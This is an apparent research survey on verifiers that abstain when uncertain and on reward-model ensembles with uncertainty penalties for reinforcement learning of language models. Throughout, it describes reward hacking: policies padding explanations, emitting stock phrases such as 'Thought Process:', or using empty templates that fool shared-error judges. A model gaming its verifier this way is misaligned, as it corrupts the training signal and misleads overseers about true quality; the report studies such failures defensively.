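# Verifiers That Abstain When Uncertain, as an Alternative to Worst-Case Robustness

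## Why a verifier might decline to judge

A verifier is a model or program that checks the output of another model. When verifiers are used to train language models, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer or argument, the verifier approves, rejects or scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-scored answers more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to learn to exploit the mistakes that raise its score. A verifier that judged every possible input correctly would solve this problem. A less demanding remedy is a verifier that lowers its score or gives no verdict when it cannot reliably judge an input.

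### The training loop

In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt, such as a theorem to prove, and samples one or more answers. The verifier scores each answer, and the algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

Where a task has a checkable result, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests, the verifier can be a short program, and the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No such program exists for an essay or for a proof in ordinary prose. There, developers train a reward model, a network that has learned from human or AI preferences to give an answer a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, explain why the training data usually consist of comparisons: people find it much easier to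 pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The network itself is often a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a lead of 1 for A means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "correct", or even "good", without a comparison to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

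Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For each prompt, the policy that does best on score minus penalty has a simple form:

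probability under the policy ∝ probability under the reference model × e^(r/τ).

The formula shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a reward model scores one type of bad argument 0.5 higher than a good one. Training then multiplies the odds of the bad type relative to good arguments by e^5, or about 148. If the reference model produced it once in a thousand answers, the trained policy can produce it about once in eight. A type that the reference model almost never produced would stay rare.

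### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits the verifier's errors, so that the verifier's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. A verifier that is accurate on average gives little protection against this. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates, and moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data.

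Measuring this effect requires a gold reward, a trusted measure of the quality that the verifier's score stands in for. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a program can compute one exactly. The policy, a model with four billion parameters, explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and names the features of the request that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features mattered. The experimenters trained the policy against a flawed verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features never lowers the score. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940 on held-out cases, while the gold reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training named eight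 features when only three determined the decision. Training on the exact reward instead raised the gold reward to an average of 0.871. This is a single testbed, and the size of the damage varied across set-ups, but all ten replication runs with the flawed verifier did worse than their controls, seven of them by more than two standard errors.

A verifier can pass a wrong answer or an invalid argument, which is a false approval, or fail a right answer or a valid argument, which is a false rejection. Suppose both errors occur at random, so that a share a of wrong answers passes and a share b of right answers fails. Wrong answers then earn an average reward of a, right answers earn 1 − b, and the difference that drives learning is 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the difference falls to 0.7, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58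 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that the worst damage comes from exploitable false approvals, which are tied to a feature the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues, whose work they review, planted such a flaw in an arithmetic checker, so that the word "python" earned approval. The policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% in a run without the flaw. Such flaws also occur without being planted. Some language-model judges approve a response that is only a colon, and when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

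*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, without a gold reward, what a developer can observe during training is in general insufficient to detect the errors that the verifier accepts. The score can rise because the model is improving or because it is making more of these errors.

### What worst-case robustness would require

One way to prevent adversaries from exploiting a verifier's errors is to make it worst-case robust, so that it gives the right verdict on every input they could choose. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines worst-case robustness as one minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. Computing this value requires first specifying which attacks are admissible.

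Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers settled on a limit to how much the attacker may change each pixel, for example 8/255 of its range. A cat altered that slightly is still a cat, so the right label is known in advance for every image the attacker may use. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that the field has not solved even this "toy" problem after a decade of work. With language models, they write, researchers almost always leave the attacks unbounded, and nobody has a clear standard for what counts as a valid one. They discuss attacks on deployed models, such as prompts that draw out harmful text, but arguments raise a similar difficulty. The distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether an argument is still sound, because reversing one inequality sign can ruin a proof, while rewording every sentence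 can leave it correct.

Could one list the ways an argument goes wrong, and harden the verifier against each? Logicians have been trying for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies records thirteen in Aristotle and eighteen informal ones in Irving Copi's twentieth-century textbook, only eleven of which go back to the Aristotelian tradition. Augustus De Morgan denied in 1847 that there was any "classification of the ways in which men may arrive at an error", a remark that *K paradigmam raziskovanja vzgoje in izobraževanja* (2018), an issue of a Slovenian education journal, quotes by way of Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies*. Gerald Massey gave a more technical reason for doubt in 1981. Fitting an argument to a valid form proves it valid, but fitting it to an invalid form proves nothing, because valid arguments fit invalid forms as well. (Every argument fits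 "something, therefore something".)

Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, argues that no general theory of fallacies is possible for arguments in ordinary language. "All Hellenes are men, therefore all Greeks are mortal" becomes valid once the reader adds that men are mortal and treats "Hellenes" and "Greeks" as synonyms. But any argument can be made valid this way, since adding "if p then q" to "p, therefore q" makes it valid whatever p and q are. Someone has to decide which additions are reasonable, and no formal system settles that. Software that checks formal proofs also depends on human interpretation. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

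A reliable grader of informal arguments may still be possible, since mathematicians referee proofs without a theory of fallacies. But we lack a way to specify the set of texts that "worst case" should range over, other than all possible texts, and no finite test covers them all.

### The third verdict

A verifier that can abstain has to meet a weaker requirement than worst-case robustness. It can approve, reject or decline to judge, and it has to be right only when it approves or rejects.

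Suppose a proof grader receives ten proofs. It gives seven verdicts, one of them wrong, and abstains on the other three. Its coverage, the share of inputs on which it gives a verdict, is 7/10, or 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate among those verdicts, is 1/7, or about 14%. If it had been forced to judge the other three proofs and got two wrong, its error rate would have been 3/10, or 30%, so abstaining cut the error rate by more than half but left three proofs unjudged. The two figures need to be read together, because a grader that abstains on almost everything can have a tiny selective risk but give the policy almost nothing to learn from. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) builds this trade-off into its set-up, in which the system can accept, appeal or abstain, and coverage is a constrained resource.

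Coverage and selective risk also depend on which proofs the grader sees, and training changes those proofs. Suppose the one error was approving a proof that hid a gap behind the words "by symmetry". If that trick earns reward, four of the next ten proofs may use it. The grader approves all four, judges three others correctly and abstains on three as before. Coverage is still 70%, but selective risk has risen from 14% to 57%. Abstention helps against reward hacking only if the grader abstains on the proofs that would otherwise fool it.

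### Two kinds of uncertainty

A verifier's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise, comes from randomness in the labels themselves. For example, two proofs may be so close in quality that annotators split evenly no matter how many a developer asks.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, uses a standard formula to separate label noise from missing knowledge. The total variance of a label is the variance between the predictions of plausible models plus the average label noise those models predict. For example, two reward models that fit the training data equally well might both give the first proof in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The models agree, so all of the variance, 0.25, is label noise. On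 another pair, one model might give the first proof a 90% chance and the other 10%. The average is again 50% and the total variance is 0.25, but 0.16 of it is disagreement between the models and only 0.09 is label noise. A verifier that reports only the average gives the same output for both pairs, even though only the second shows a sign of missing knowledge. Missing knowledge is usually measured by the disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of verifiers trained for the same job.

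An uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong, so *RewardUQ* sorts predictions by confidence as well as by correctness. The proof grader in the example gave six verdicts that were confident and correct and one that was confident and false, and its confidence was too low in three cases. Abstention does not catch confident false predictions.

### Three designs with one name

Researchers use the label "uncertainty-aware" for designs that affect the policy in quite different ways. A reward model might, for example, give a proof in unusual notation a score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.3.

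The most common design lowers the score by subtracting an uncertainty penalty, λ times the uncertainty. With λ = 1, the proof scores 0.5. The policy still receives that score, so if competing proofs score 0.4, training reinforces this one whether or not it is sound.

A verifier can instead withhold its verdict when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The proof then has no score, so the developer has to decide how to handle it, for example by leaving it out of the update or sending it to a human grader.

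Novelty detection compares a proof with the verifier's training data and flags the proof if it is unfamiliar. It does not need the verifier's verdict. It may flag a sound proof because of its notation and let through a false one written in textbook style. A flag affects training only if a developer links it to a penalty or a withheld verdict.

This report is about verifiers that abstain, whereas some related work studies systems in which the policy abstains, by answering "I don't know" or by holding an answer back. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), for example, a gate decides whether the system acts on the model's answer. The verifier by default judges every round, including those where the gate held the answer back, because the method needs those judgements to certify its thresholds.

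How much such a verifier can achieve depends on two things. The first is whether unfamiliarity is easier to detect than error, and the cases above point both ways. A lone colon is unlike any proof a grader was trained on, so even a crude novelty detector should catch it. But the padded explanations in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues were of ordinary length and unusual only in how many features they cited, the one thing the verifier did not penalise. The second is what the policy learns from answers the verifier declines to judge. Counting them as failures teaches the policy something different from leaving them out.

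## Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between reward models

Reward models that fit the same training data should agree on answers similar to those in the data but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement within an ensemble can be used to measure missing knowledge.

### Building an ensemble

The developer trains K reward models on the same preferences, varying something random between them, and has each one score the same answer. The mean of the K scores becomes the ensemble's score r, and their standard deviation becomes its uncertainty u:

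r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( [(r₁ − r)² + … + (r_K − r)²] / (K − 1) )

Suppose five models score a proof in unusual notation at 1.1, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.8 and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.36, so u = √(0.36/4) = 0.3. For a proof in a familiar style, the same models might give 0.85, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75. The mean is again 0.8, but u is only about 0.04.

This works only if the models' scores are on a common scale. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so two models that rank all answers identically could still be 100 points apart, which would make u huge. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same term and notes that developers often overlook it.

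### What the members can differ in

Most reward models start as a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one pretrained model K times on the preference data, using a different random seed each time. Building a pretraining-seed ensemble means repeating the pretraining as well, so that its members have different starting weights and different samples of training text, but this takes far more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model five times per task.

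With either kind, the developer has to store K complete networks and run all of them on every answer the policy generates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces storage and training compute. The developer keeps the large network fixed and trains only an adapter for each member, which is a small set of extra matrices that modify the network's layers. Scoring an answer still takes one run of the network per adapter.

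Putting K small networks, called heads, on top of one large network takes even less compute. The large network processes each answer once and passes the same embedding, a list of numbers, to every head. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* had eight adapters or twenty heads. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network and imitates an ensemble by scoring each answer twenty times, switching off random parts of the embedding each time.

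Sharing a fixed network reduces diversity, because the heads can disagree only about how to use its embedding. If the network gives a flawed proof and a sound one the same embedding, each head gives both proofs the same score, and adding more heads won't help tell them apart.

A Bayesian last layer replaces the K heads with a formula. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z. A method called the Laplace approximation treats the weights as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution around the best-fitting values. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of the score is

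u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = cI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer, I is the identity matrix, and the constant c reflects how narrow a range of weights the developer assumed before training. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, c is 1, and the training set has 99 pairs. In every pair, the two embeddings differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with the embedding (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.1. One with the embedding (0, 1) gets an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs gave no information about the second number. In effect, the formula computes how much infinitely many last layers drawn from that distribution would disagree.

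### Comparing the designs

*RewardUQ*, a study from ETH Zurich, compared heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer. Each design was trained on three preference datasets, ranging from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Each answer received an interval, such as its score plus or minus twice its uncertainty, and a prediction counted as confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 with uncertainties of 0.05 give the intervals 0.7–0.9 and 0.4–0.6, so the prediction is confident. With uncertainties of 0.1, the intervals overlap and the prediction isn't confident. The confident-false rate is the share of all pairs that a model orders wrongly with confidence.

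The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the heads on one dataset. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Networks that another team had already fine-tuned as reward models, on about 26 million preference pairs, did better than general-purpose ones, especially in designs that keep the embedding fixed. They were more accurate and had a better balance of confident correct predictions to confident errors. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As size grew, the rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose.

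The comparison ranks models by a score that rewards confidence as well as accuracy, so it is only a rough guide for building a verifier that abstains. For example, two models might each order 100 pairs correctly and 10 wrongly. The first is confident about 40 of the correct pairs and 2 of the wrong ones, and the second is confident about 70 and 5. The second model ranks higher, with a score of 0.52 to the first's 0.33, although it makes more than twice as many confident errors. If both gave verdicts only when confident, the second would have a coverage of 68% and a selective risk of 6.7%, compared with 38% and 4.8% for the first. A developer who is mainly worried about false approvals might well prefer the first.

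The team chose not to train policies against these reward models. They measured uncertainty on a fixed test set, and this may be a poor guide to uncertainty on answers that a policy has learned to write.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between reward models can reveal an error only if some of them don't make it. Suppose a policy uses the "by symmetry" trick in a proof, and all five reward models have learned from the preference data that short, confident-sounding proofs tend to be preferred. They might score the proof at 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.8, for an uncertainty of 0.05. The ensemble's uncertainty is then lower for this flawed proof, which it wrongly approves, than for a sound proof in unusual notation.

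Eisenstein and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this problem. They trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with a source text. The 25 models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed were more alike, and tended to overrate the same answers.

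Ensembles benefit from diversity in pretraining. When the largest single reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation by a separate language model revealed more reward hacking.

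Even the pretraining-seed ensembles missed some errors. Training the assistant against one turned about half of its replies into lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries in the consistency task got shorter and omitted numbers. Training against the individual members produced the same kinds of change, so disagreement between them could not reveal these errors.

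Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so each model could learn to favor slightly longer summaries. All of the models would then extrapolate in the same direction when the policy wrote something much longer than any training example. The researchers suggest looking for methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data.

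### Counting independent judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides evidence on whether models from different companies make more independent errors. Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

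For each pair of judges, Kohli computed φ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges always err together. The average was 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples converts this into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

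The result is 1.96 for five judges and approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, as k grows, so a hundred judges with the same average correlation would give a result only a little higher than nine would.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A panel that abstained whenever its judges disagreed would abstain on those 22. It would give a verdict on 319 items (32% coverage), and 9.1% of those verdicts would be wrong (its selective risk), compared with 28% for a majority vote on every item. So disagreement does help predict errors in ordinary data. But if the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

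Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. These models are no longer current. Some of the test items are ambiguous even to people, but that doesn't account for most of the effect. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel's effective number of votes was still only 2.67, compared with 5.8 for ten human labels per item on the full set.

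Sampling several answers from one model and treating their agreement as confidence takes fewer resources than using a panel. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined this method in a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from an eight-billion-parameter model. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, all eight first answers agreed in 746 cases, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the samples were unanimous less often, in 29% of cases, but 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A fixed rule such as "answer when all eight agree" can therefore be tolerable on one set of questions and useless on a harder one.

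Wang and colleagues also tried to expose shared errors by adding information. Their system retrieves documents with evidence against a unanimous answer, then has the model use them to answer eight more times. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where the original was wrong, depending on the benchmark, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it was right. They combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. This is an improvement on unanimity alone, but most of the wrong answers did not change after the model saw the counter-evidence.

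### An ensemble under training

The medical questions and sentence pairs were fixed, but a policy's answers change during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics without an answer key. An evaluator model was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

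The researchers then replaced the single evaluator with four: the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward, now averaged over the four, rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts used only the average of the scores, not their spread, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a penalty for disagreement would have delayed the collapse. It does show that a policy trained on the average score can find errors shared by models from several developers. In a separate run with a single evaluator, showing it the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

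### What averaging removes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about how the policy changes as an ensemble of reward models grows. The theorem treats the reward models as independent draws from one training procedure, so each has its own random errors plus any bias that the procedure gives to all of them. It also assumes that scores are bounded and that policy training finds the exact optimum of score minus KL penalty.

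Under these assumptions, as the ensemble size K grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. If the average reward model equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble gives a policy arbitrarily close to one trained on the gold reward. If the average is biased, the policy instead converges to one that is optimal for the biased reward.

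If an ensemble overrates a type of bad argument by 0.5 on average, the odds of that type are multiplied by about 148 when the penalty strength τ is 0.1, just as with a single reward model. If the individual models' overratings vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 100 models has a standard deviation of only 0.03. With more models, the multiplier varies less and settles near 148.

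The theorem is less useful for deciding how many members to train. The 1/√K rate is multiplied by a constant, which the proof allows to be as large as about five billion for scores between −1 and 1 with τ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so it remains unclear how quickly real ones approach the limit.

### What disagreement can measure

The convergence theorem concerns the ensemble's mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed the disagreement itself. In their simplest model, each judge's error on an answer is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part of its own, and these parts are independent. Write S for the variance of the shared part, V for the variance of each judge's own part, and K for the number of judges. Then

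variance of the error in the mean score = S + V/K,

expected disagreement = V × (K − 1)/K,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared error S appears in the first line and is absent from the second.

A panel of judges that disagrees less can have a less accurate mean. If four judges share nearly all their error, with S = 1 and V = 0.1, their disagreement is 0.075 and the error in their mean has a variance of 1.025. If four other judges share none of their error, with S = 0 and V = 1, their disagreement is 0.75, ten times as high, but the error in their mean has a variance of only 0.25.

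Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the scores can recover the graders' shared error. If four graders all give a proof 0.9, they may be accurate, or the proof's true quality may be 0.2 and they may all overrate it by 0.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a set of known answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

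These formulas describe averages over many answers, so disagreement could still be usefully correlated with shared error across individual answers. Unfamiliar input, for example, might raise both. The panel that Kohli studied showed a similar pattern, with an error rate of 9% when the judges agreed and 37% when they didn't. But the scores don't guarantee that the correlation will hold for new answers, and a policy in training earns reward by finding answers for which it fails.

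Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the error left after averaging can inflate the score of an answer chosen by search. When the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of N candidate answers, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln N) on average, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the error in the mean score. With N = 32, the bound is about 1.3 for the panel with independent errors and 2.7 for the panel with shared ones. Raising N from 32 to 1,024 increases the bound by only about 41%.

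The bound assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. An extension covers an adaptive search, provided the limit on large errors still holds given everything the search has tried so far. Afrin and Shihab caution that this condition can fail when a policy is trained against the judges, so the bound doesn't establish how far reward hacking can go.

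Their experiments with real reward models are consistent with the formulas. A panel of four reward models from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, averaging five reward models instead of using one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by 0.107, but raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose clearly better answers than the plain mean. The policy in this test solved only about 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

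In a pilot experiment, Afrin and Shihab tested whether disagreement is at least a good guide for choosing training data. They selected the prompts on which the judges disagreed most and trained a policy on preference pairs for those prompts, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. An outside judge then rated the policy. The pilot used only three training seeds, too few to establish a benefit or rule out a sizeable one.

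## Lowering the reward where the verifier is uncertain

The developer has to combine an ensemble's scores for an answer into a single reward for the policy. The mean ignores how much the members disagree. More cautious rules lower the reward when the members disagree, so the policy gains less from an answer that only some of them overrate.

### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For scores r₁, …, r_K with mean r and standard deviation u, they are:

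mean rule: reward = r

minimum rule: reward = min(r₁, …, r_K)

variance rule: reward = r − λu²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other researchers subtract λu instead, so that the penalty is in the same units as the score.

In the earlier example, a proof in unusual notation and one in a familiar style both had a mean score of 0.8, so the mean rule rewards them equally. The minimum rule gives 0.5 for the unusual proof and 0.75 for the familiar one. With λ = 1, the variance rule gives 0.71 for the unusual proof and almost exactly 0.8 for the familiar one.

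The minimum rule has no constant to tune, and it keeps an overrated answer from getting too high a reward as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. But one member's mistaken low score is enough to give a good answer a low reward. The variance rule is gentler but depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty, so a λ that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another.

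### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who wants the reward to be low and can change how much each member's score counts. Each member starts with a weight of 1/K. The adversary chooses new weights q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(K qᵢ).

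The first sum is the reweighted average score. The second is the KL divergence of the new weights from equal weights, and β is the price the adversary pays per unit of divergence. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1, gives

qᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/β) / (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_K/β)),

so the adversary moves weight towards the low scores. Write C for the average of e^(−rᵢ/β) over the members. Then log(K qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log C, and the second sum, multiplied by β, equals −Σ qᵢrᵢ − β log C. Its first part cancels the reweighted average, which leaves

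reward = −β log C = −β log E[exp(−rᵢ/β)],

where E is the average over the members. The formula also works for a continuous distribution of scores, such as the bell curve from a Bayesian last layer. In finance it is known as the entropic risk measure.

When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the reward equals the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score almost for free. To see that the reward then approaches the minimum, rewrite the formula as

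reward = r_min − β log E[exp(−(rᵢ − r_min)/β)].

As β approaches 0, the exponential approaches 0 for every member above the minimum and stays at 1 for those at the minimum. If m members share the lowest score, the logarithm approaches the fixed number log(m/K), so its product with β approaches 0.

For values of β in between, the formula expands into a series:

reward = r − u²/(2β) + s/(6β²) − …,

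where s is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the scores are. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). If the scores follow a bell curve, all the later terms are zero and the variance rule is exact.

Uncertainty alone doesn't imply that the reward should be lower. Hahami and colleagues also treat policy training as Bayesian inference and average over the possible rewards, with no adversary. The resulting reward is β log E[exp(rᵢ/β)], which is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises it. The reason for a penalty is that the policy searches for overrated answers, which makes it reasonable to model an adversary.

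### A panel split eight to two

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a proof +1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1, and the sample variance, with K − 1 in the denominator, is 0.71.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | 0.24 | −2.96 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two critics from 20% to 65%. This lowers the average score to −0.30, and a penalty of 0.47 brings the total to about 0.18. The variance rule gives a similar total. At β = 0.1, the adversary gives the critics nearly all the weight, and the exact reward of −0.84 is close to the minimum. The variance rule gives −2.96, which no weighting of the ten scores could produce because it is lower than all of them.

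The variance rule goes wrong because it treats the scores as normally distributed. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance includes some scores far below −1, which a strong adversary would exploit, but the real panel has no such scores. The approximation is good when the disagreement is small compared with β and can be very poor otherwise.

If all ten models give a proof −1, the variance is zero and the variance rule gives a reward of −1. At β = 0.1, the policy would get a higher reward for that proof than for one that eight of the ten models approve. With this eight-to-two split, the variance rule's reward falls below the lowest score once λ exceeds 2.25. A developer could prevent this by using the lowest score as a floor for the reward.

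Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% when the ensemble has five members and the scores are normally distributed.

### Training policies with a penalty

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed, and used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The main results are for reward models with 44 million parameters.

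One optimisation method was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n as high as 12,500, the ensembles achieved a gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold reward never fell as n grew under the minimum and variance rules, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

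The other optimisation method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing reward hacking took a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the policy's gold reward.

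With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores for the policy's answers grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. So training on the mean moved the policy towards answers the reward models disagreed about, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

The gold reward in this experiment is the output of a reward model, so the experiment treats that model's errors as correct. The results show that a penalty can protect against errors that come from small models and noisy labels. They provide less evidence about errors that every ensemble member learns from human preferences.

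In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five adapters on one network instead of five complete reward models. They wanted a second penalty because the KL penalty can fail on individual answers. The KL penalty for a sampled answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's. If the policy gives a poor answer a lower probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

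Adapters trained in the usual way were too similar. Their disagreement rose steeply early in training, and after that it was nearly the same for good answers as for answers from a policy that had been hacking the reward. The researchers therefore added a training term that pushes the adapters' matrices to differ. With this term, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

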